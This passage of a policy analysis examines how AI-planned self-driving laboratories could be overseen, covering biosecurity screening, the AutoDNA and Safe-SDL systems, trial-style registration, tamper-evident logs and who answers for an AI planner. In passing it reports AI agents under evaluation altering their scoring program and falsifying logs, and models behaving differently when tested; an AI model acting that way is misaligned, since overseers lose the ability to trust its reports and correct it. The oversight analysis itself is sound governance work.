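| Animals | Committee approval for species covered by federal law or funding rules | Government licences for work on living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses | Official authorisation of projects on the same animals |

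*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

None of these triggers depends on whether a person or a planner chose the experiment. This is useful because a laboratory can't avoid review by letting software decide. It also means that a planner doesn't trigger extra review by changing direction, even if it does so every ten minutes.

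### A list that meets something new

Earlier US oversight relied mainly on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A list has advantages for an AI-planned campaign. Software can check every proposal against it in milliseconds, and two laboratories using the same list will get the same answer.

A list of banned substances offers less protection the more inventive the planner is. Suppose that in cycle 4,000 the planner designs a solvent that nobody has ever made. The software searches the list, finds no match and lets the equipment proceed. But the lack of a match doesn't show that the solvent is safe, because nobody has had the chance to assess it.

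A trigger based on outcomes can cover a new material because it concerns what the material might do. Applying it requires predicting those effects, and the prediction may be wrong. A planner that changes an enzyme to survive heat may also change how it affects the lungs, and if the campaign measures only heat resistance, nobody will notice. Under the July 2026 policy, people attest to a project before it begins, but by cycle 4,000 the planner may be working on something they did not foresee.

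Repeating the prediction in every cycle would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 14,400 cycles a day, one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, and an automated check catches 95% of dangerous proposals while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The check would flag about 145 proposals a day, of which one or two would be dangerous. Reviewing all of them at 15 minutes each would take about 36 hours.

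Listing permitted materials handles novelty better than listing prohibited ones, because the planner can't use an unknown solvent until reviewers approve it. A laboratory could include a list of permitted materials in its approved limits and have experts judge the likely outcomes only when the planner asks for a new class of material. The drawback is that the most original proposals wait longest. The planner can also still combine permitted materials in a dangerous way.

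DNA synthesis screening has an advantage over project-level review because it happens with every order. If a planner changes direction and needs new DNA, an outside supplier checks the new sequence, whereas most chemicals have no comparable check. The screening depends on a list and an algorithm for recognising sequences of concern, which the US standards agency, NIST, will maintain. NTI wants NIST to also test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

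### AutoDNA

AutoDNA is a self-driving laboratory for molecular biology at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its developers described it in *Nature* in November 2026. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents choose the reagents, write the protocol, control the instruments and assess the results.

EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) reports that the AutoDNA laboratory links more than 20 types of instrument. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored digital information in DNA and recovered it exactly, which took 11,382 hardware operations. In another, it made DNA with yields comparable to experts' yields. It also identified a cancer mutation that clinical testing had found.

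AutoDNA tests the instrument code in a simulation before an experiment runs. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that this can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. These checks provide operational safety, meaning the equipment follows its instructions without breaking anything or hurting anyone nearby.

Biosecurity means preventing people from using biology to cause harm deliberately. In a commentary on the AutoDNA paper that Turner quotes, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. A simulation can confirm that a protocol will work, but it can't show who asked for it or why. If the request is malicious, better operational safety makes the harmful experiment more likely to succeed.

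The two goals overlap. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, observes that tracking dangerous materials and restricting access to them mainly prevent theft and deliberate release, but also make accidents less likely. GovAI is also concerned about people with harmless or unclear intentions, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who may work with dangerous materials without proper training. Screening their proposals could protect them as well as others.

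The amount of human oversight at AutoDNA is in dispute. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that users set up an operation and then can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of the developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that require human authorisation and a way to pause experiments. EconoTimes reports that people only maintained the equipment. Turner adds that they prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results.

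Turner is cautious about how much danger this implies. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work. The broader worry is that automated laboratories could replace hands-on skill. In Asia Times, he compares two studies of people with little biology training. In one, access to AI models made participants four times as accurate on tasks such as troubleshooting virology protocols. In the other, done in a real laboratory, AI help did not significantly affect whether participants could complete a full workflow, although they did better on most individual tasks.

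A lack of practical skill plausibly still held the novices back, and robots could supply some of that skill. The studies differed in other ways, so this is not certain. Turner recommends testing what users can do with a complete system, including whether its screening recognises prohibited requests.

Public rules have only begun to address such laboratories. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that existing policy did not deal with the dual-use concerns raised by combining capable AI models with laboratories that people can operate remotely. The US screening policy in November partly addressed those concerns by covering benchtop DNA machines, but only for users with federal funding.

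### Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper from several Chinese universities and institutes, proposes a safety design for self-driving laboratories. Because an AI system can write a valid command with dangerous physical results, the design places software that the planner does not control between the planner and the equipment.

The laboratory first defines the conditions in which it may operate, such as maximum temperatures, compatible chemicals and areas that robots must avoid. Each command then goes through five steps, which the paper calls CRUTD:

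1. **Create:** the planner submits the change it wants.
2. **Read:** the system reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. **Undergo:** a simulation predicts what will happen.
4. **Test:** software compares the prediction with the limits.
5. **Do:** the equipment acts, and sensors monitor it.

In one case study, a planner issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the mixture would reach 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software allows it.

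While the equipment is running, another layer changes commands as little as safety requires. Write $h$ for the distance from a limit, such as the number of degrees below a maximum temperature. If the planner asks for a control setting $u_{AI}$, the software chooses the closest setting $u$ that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h \ge 0$$

The margin may shrink, but it must do so more slowly as it gets smaller, at a rate set by the constant $\gamma$. With a limit of 150 °C and $\gamma$ at 0.1 per minute, a reactor at 100 °C may warm by up to 5 degrees a minute, and at 140 °C by only 1 degree. If the planner's command would warm the reactor by 8 degrees a minute at 140 °C, this rule reduces the rate to 1 degree a minute.

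The mathematics guarantees that the reactor stays below the limit if the software's model of the reactor is right. Suppose the reaction adds 3 degrees a minute that the model leaves out, and the planner keeps requesting as much heat as the software allows. The temperature will pass the limit and settle at 180 °C, where the software applies enough cooling to offset the extra heat. New reactions are the most likely to release heat that nobody has modelled.

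*Safe-SDL* did not test the complete design in a working laboratory. It draws on LabSafety Bench, an existing test on which AI models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards, and on case studies of systems that other teams built. The test results are a good reason not to rely on a model's own judgement, but they do not measure how well the proposed checks work. The paper leaves results from deployment to future versions.

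*Safe-SDL* suggests that a laboratory move to a higher level of autonomy after a number of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. This rule looks too weak for fast campaigns. With 95% confidence, 300 operations without an incident rule out only incident rates above 1%. At 14,400 cycles a day, a rate just below 1% would mean more than 140 incidents a day.

For deliberate misuse, *Safe-SDL* proposes filtering the planner's requests and allowing only listed materials. The list is the stronger safeguard because it would still work if someone tricked the planner. Most of the design, however, depends on quantities that a sensor can measure or a simulation can predict, and no sensor can measure what a customer intends to do with a recipe.

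### A panel for harms to society

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a process Stanford University has tried for reviewing the harms that ethics review boards leave out. Researchers applying for certain grants write a statement about how their project might harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

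Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the process again (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project (37% to 77%). These intervals imply that only about 26 researchers responded. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and who was represented in the data.

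The answers show that researchers found the process tolerable and often useful, but not that it prevented any harm, which would be very difficult to measure in a year. People who depend on a grant programme may also be reluctant to criticise its conditions.

A panel of this kind could consider the poison recipe that a trial-style board would ignore. Before an AI-planned campaign began, the panel could ask what the planner might discover by accident, who would see the results, and which discoveries the laboratory would keep out of its public records. The panel would need to meet again when the planner moved into a new class of materials, because the original statement would no longer describe the work.

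The Stanford panel gets its authority from the grant, just as the US dual-use and screening policies get much of theirs from federal funding. A company that pays for its own campaign has no grant for a panel to withhold.

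## Registration, responsibility and the power to refuse

Drug companies follow trial rules mainly because a regulator can refuse to let them sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

The testing and the veto reinforce each other. A company takes the regulator's advice on trial design because the same regulator will later judge the trial. The company usually has other drugs in development, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator even after one approval.

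A fine is much weaker than the power to refuse approval. If a drug would sell $1 billion a year, each day's delay in approval costs the company about $2.7 million in sales. The FDA can fine a company at most $10,000 a day for failing to report a trial's results, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws the same contrast with technology companies, which can treat fines as a budget item.

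Medical journals add a second pressure. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) explains that since 2005 an international committee of journal editors has required researchers to register a trial in advance as a condition of publication. A registry is a public database that describes each trial and the outcome it will measure. Somebody can also always be held responsible. US law places the duty to report on the sponsor and certain investigators, according to *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

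The results of most AI-planned campaigns can be used without a regulator first confirming them. A company whose planner finds a tougher coating may have to satisfy chemical safety rules, but no regulator has to agree that the coating is tougher. If the planner finds a drug candidate instead, the company needs the FDA's permission to test it in people and again to sell it, so a false lead should fail in trials.

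Even then, the regulator judges the molecule, not the search that produced it. The application does not have to state how many compounds the planner tried, and any laboratory accident would have happened years before. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher, told the trade publication GEN that manufacturing standards, inspections and drug rules provide several later checks on AI's work. He added that it is still unclear how companies should tell regulators about AI's part in their experiments.

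### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) had funded to test drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

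Investigators had registered none of the earlier trials before publication and all of the later ones. Registration makes it harder to measure many outcomes and then present the most successful as the main one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, 48% to 56% of the later trials could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

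The study is observational, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't show that registration caused the change. Because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI also became more directly involved in running the trials. 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so registration can hardly have influenced their original design, although it could still have committed them to a main outcome before publication.

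A change in endpoints does not seem to explain the decline. About 16 of the earlier trials, compared with four of the later ones, used a surrogate such as blood pressure or artery width as the main outcome, and surrogates are often easier to improve than survival. But the decline is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. About seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterwards.

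The main evidence on the other side comes from *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017), which compared registered and unregistered trials directly rather than comparing two periods. It found little evidence that registered trials were less likely to report positive findings. This comparison has a weakness too, since researchers who register trials may differ from those who don't.

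Late registration might also weaken any effect. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in digestive and liver medicine and found that 312 were registered, a fifth of them only retrospectively. Registration probably helps when it happens early and somebody compares the entry with the published paper, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

### Trials that never report

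Registries also show which trials have not reported results. The FDA (2026) found no results on the US registry for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. RAPS notes that the agency had not fined anyone for failing to report results in the previous five years. The agency went further in October, when it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, as Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

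Sponsors in the European Union have had a similar legal duty to report results since 2022, under Article 37 of the Clinical Trials Regulation, cited in the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). According to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, 116 of the first 234 drug trials due to report did so on time, 20 were late and 98 published no substantive results.

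The European Medicines Agency began publishing the reporting rate after 20 health groups complained. Its latest figures show that less than 10% of results are missing, according to Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. An independent dashboard gives a different rate, perhaps because it lacks data on which sponsors have received extensions. Regulators don't appear to check whether the uploaded documents contain everything the law requires.

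Companies may have less reason to finish studies once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further study. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many such studies are still late. However, RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research that found companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten drugs, so the problem may be delay more than refusal.

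### What a campaign could register

A register of AI-planned campaigns would need entries at both the start and the end, because nobody can know in advance how many hypotheses an open search will try. It might contain the following:

| Entry | When the laboratory files it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and approved limits | Before the first cycle | Everyone, with sensitive materials named only by class |
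| Planner's version, instructions and scoring rule | Before the first cycle | An outside custodian |
| Final test and its threshold | Before the first cycle | Everyone |
| Number of candidates tried, submitted and passed | At the end, or every few months | Everyone |
| Complete log | Continuously | The custodian, and reviewers who need it |

Readers can use the number of candidates to judge how much luck could have contributed to a discovery, but the laboratory has to define in advance what counts as a candidate. A planner may consider a million recipes in software, make 10,000 and send 20 for a final test. All three numbers are informative, but a company that could choose among them afterwards would probably publish the smallest.

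Late registration would be a bigger problem than in medicine, because a planner could run campaigns overnight and the laboratory could register only those that had gone well by morning. One remedy is to lock the equipment until it receives a registration number. The US screening policy for synthetic DNA already uses a similar lock on benchtop machines. Since a laboratory can usually alter its own software, the custodian should also check the number of registered cycles against purchases of materials or the instruments' counters.

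### Logs that nobody can read

A clinical trial's files rarely show every analysis that researchers tried and abandoned. An automated laboratory can record them all, which is an advantage over medicine. In their roadmap for autonomous science, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that reproducing a result requires a record of the whole run, including the plan, each call to other software, the versions of the data and model, the human approvals and the outcome of any checks.

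They also want laboratories to record AI's contributions automatically. Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but evidence cited in the roadmap suggests that these policies have done little to reduce undisclosed AI-assisted writing.

Such a record is too long for a person to read. The agent in Liu and colleagues' study made 465 tool calls to screen 28 wells. At that rate, the 29,527 recipes in the GPT-5 protein campaign would have produced about 490,000 calls. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need around 1,360 hours, or 34 working weeks.

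But a reviewer can search a log without reading all of it. Software can count the candidates, list every repeated measurement and show whether the planner mostly repeated the measurements that gave disappointing results. The reviewer can then examine a random sample of entries to check that the log matches what the instruments did.

The agent should not write the log. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give this advice for AI agents in general, citing an incident at OpenAI earlier in 2026 in which agents under evaluation altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. A log can also leave out work done before logging began. Liu and colleagues' agent had already made 11 injections when its campaign officially started.

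Companies will reasonably object that a full log reveals trade secrets, since a list of 10,000 failed recipes would save a competitor months of work. A laboratory can keep the log private and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that software computes from it. Changing a single character of the log would change the code. If a buyer or a court later needs the log, the laboratory can disclose it, and they can check that it still produces the published code and so hasn't been edited.

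A fingerprint doesn't show that the file was truthful or complete. A company could also file fingerprints for ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. The register should therefore show how many entries each laboratory has filed and which remain sealed.

Some details, such as the recipe for a toxic compound, would be dangerous to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for AI companies that would suit these cases. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would learn that the record exists, who made the decision and what happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that secrecy and accountability conflict here and that people will disagree about where to draw the line.

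### Who answers for the planner

An AI planner can't fill the role of a trial's investigator. Nobody can fine it or bar it from research, and the laboratory may have replaced it with a newer version by the time a problem comes to light. A person or an organisation has to answer for its decisions, and there are three obvious candidates:

| Candidate | What they control | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
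| The person who approved the limits | Materials, quantities, budget and when to pause | How the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions |
| The laboratory's owner | Equipment, staff, waste, and the pay and workload of reviewers | What the planner is doing from day to day |
| The model's developer | Training, built-in safeguards and updates | Which equipment the model is running, and for what purpose |

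The overfilled plate in the GPT-5 campaign shows why the choice is difficult. OpenAI made the model that designed the plate, Ginkgo owned the robots, and by one account technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway.

The owner should be mainly responsible for a campaign, as a sponsor is for a trial. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug's sponsor is the firm that submits the application, even if somebody else discovered the molecule. An owner could not blame the planner for an unsafe campaign, just as a sponsor could not blame the discoverer for a badly run trial. The owner also decides whether reviewers have enough time to do their work.

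The person who approved the planner's limits is the closest equivalent to a clinical trial's investigator, and should answer for that decision. If she let the planner use a new solvent without asking how it affects the waste containers, she should have to explain why. But if her employer gave her five minutes to review the limits and no power to refuse them, her name on the form mainly protects the employer.

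The developer should be accountable for describing the model accurately to customers and for telling them when the model changes. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to treat models like instruments, keep a record of each version, and prevent anyone from silently replacing a model during a campaign.

Naming the individual responsible for a decision can backfire. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to publishing surgeons' death rates, which can lead surgeons to refuse the sickest patients. An approver who fears blame for every bad outcome may likewise allow only safe, dull experiments. They suggest judging the decision by what the approver knew at the time and how she responded to any warnings, so that she could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

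They also propose a register of AI agents that lists each agent's owner, one-line purpose, permissions and expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but they call the figure rough, and a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. A laboratory could use such a register to find planners that can still operate its equipment after the researchers who set them up have left.

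Responsibility is harder to assign when several institutions share a campaign. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that liability and ownership become unclear as soon as an agent at one institution runs an instrument at another. For the first year, their roadmap calls for screening where a digital design becomes a physical experiment, checks throughout an experiment, and a shared test of reproducibility. The target for the second year is to give agents identities that institutions can recognise and to agree on how to govern them.

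The roadmap recommends deciding how much freedom to give an agent by considering the cost, risk and reversibility of each action, and extending that freedom only as evidence of reliability accumulates. It also calls for an independent measurement, outside the agent's control, before any action with serious consequences. These rules are sensible, but the roadmap presents its targets as commitments that research programmes may adopt, so a laboratory that ignores them faces no penalty unless its funder imposes one.

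### An approval gate for AI models

Several proposals would give a regulator the same power over advanced AI that the FDA has over drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which a company could not legally market a model, or in some cases develop one, until it had satisfied a regulator through experiments that the model was safe. The scheme is attractive because the company would have to produce the evidence before anyone was exposed to the risk.

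Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes approval work for drugs and find that advanced AI models meet few of the same conditions. They don't discuss laboratory campaigns, but the same conditions can be applied to them:

| Condition | Drug | Advanced AI model | AI-planned campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define what it is approving | A molecule | Difficult, because users can modify a model or connect it to tools | An objective and a set of limits, if changes need approval |
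| People know what could go wrong and how to test for it | Mostly, as with liver damage | Often not | For familiar materials, but less so for new ones |
| The regulator can see the tests | Yes, through registered trials | Only in part | Yes, if an outsider holds the log |
| Avoiding the regulator is difficult | Yes, since insurers and doctors also check | Less so, since people can copy a model or develop it abroad | No, since a private laboratory can work unseen |

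In their view, the most serious obstacles for AI models are enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm. Researchers running a drug trial can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI catastrophes, and a model may behave better during a test than in use.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that an approval system for AI is impossible. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could report new projects to a regulator. Drug approval took decades to develop. A US law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them only once they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, could similarly provide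 the experience that a later approval system would need. But the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough.

The United States may already have an informal version. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a White House order on testing advanced models had created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Companies had held models back and then released them, but nobody outside the process could tell what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes such regulation in general, but this complaint should worry supporters of approval too. The FDA publishes what it expects of a trial, so a company can plan to meet the standard.

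### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, start from a more modest demand. They want each AI company to say publicly who can stop a dangerous project, and they propose three measures:

- **A named person for each important decision.** The company records who decided, who objected beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse the decision.
- **A supervisor with the power to stop work.** A team inside the company, paid from a common fund, could block certain steps, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.
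- **Two published times.** One is how long the company took to build a model, and the other is how long independent reviewers took to check it.

The third measure borrows pre-registration from medicine. An independent body decides in advance what counts as a complete review, so the company can't declare the checking finished when it wants to release the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues are concerned with what they call review debt, which accumulates when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building.

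A fast campaign can build up review debt within hours. One way to limit it is to cap the number of experiments whose delayed results are still unknown, as suggested earlier for the leaking waste containers.

A company can publish its answers immediately and on its own. The power to stop work would require a contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would bind companies that refuse to sign. They also warn that regulators may not use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The FDA's unused fines for missing trial results are a milder example.

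Their paper supports these ideas with fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that stops a car factory. The authors describe the examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the measures would work for AI. Most of the older safeguards governed slower activities within one country, with risks that people could describe in advance. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

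One of their requirements is a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. Liu and colleagues never used their emergency stop during the campaign. The requirement would be easy to apply in a laboratory, which could have an outsider trigger the stop once a month, without warning the staff, and record how long the equipment took to reach a safe state.

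### Approving a model and approving a campaign

Even a perfect system for approving models would leave most of a campaign unexamined. A regulator can test whether a language model gives instructions for making a poison, but it can't know whether a customer will connect the model to a coating machine or to a reactor full of flammable solvent. The laboratory's ventilation, waste containers and staffing matter as much as the model, and only a review of the campaign would cover them.

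Approving the campaign doesn't make model testing unnecessary either. A laboratory's reviewers can set limits on temperature and materials, but they are unlikely to discover that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. They also can't repeat a developer's safety research for every new version. In practice, model evaluators should report known weaknesses, and the people who approve a campaign should set limits that hold even if the model has unknown ones.

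Requiring a government licence for every campaign would be excessive. Most campaigns are no more dangerous than the same experiments done by hand, and laboratories could easily divide or rename their work to avoid the requirement. Prior approval makes more sense for work with dangerous organisms and for the changes of material or scale that would already trigger a mandatory pause. The laboratory's own reviewers could review many of these cases, and public regulators could review the most dangerous.

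### What binds an AI-run laboratory in late 2026

An AI-run laboratory must follow the same rules on workplace safety, hazardous chemicals and waste as any other laboratory, in addition to the research rules described earlier. A company developing a drug must also meet the FDA's requirements for electronic records and manufacturing, which Cong counts among the later checks on AI.

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to impose a general duty to register an AI-planned campaign, keep its full log or name a person who answers for the planner. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues reported in July 2026 that screening between digital design and physical experiment was still largely voluntary. They mention a proposal that commercial laboratories running experiments for remote customers check who those customers are and form a security consortium, as companies that make synthetic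 DNA have done. The November screening policy makes some screening compulsory for federally funded users of DNA and RNA.

The main voluntary commitments by AI companies concern models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Microsoft published a draft code requiring its models never to resist correction or shutdown. None had yet said who outside the company could stop anything. The promises also do not cover customers' laboratories.

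Journals and funders could act sooner than governments. A journal could refuse a paper reporting an AI-planned discovery unless the laboratory had registered the campaign beforehand, and a funder could withhold part of a grant until the laboratory files its final counts. A company that pays for its own research and publishes nothing could ignore journals and funders, so its customers would have to ask for the registration and the confirmatory results before they buy.
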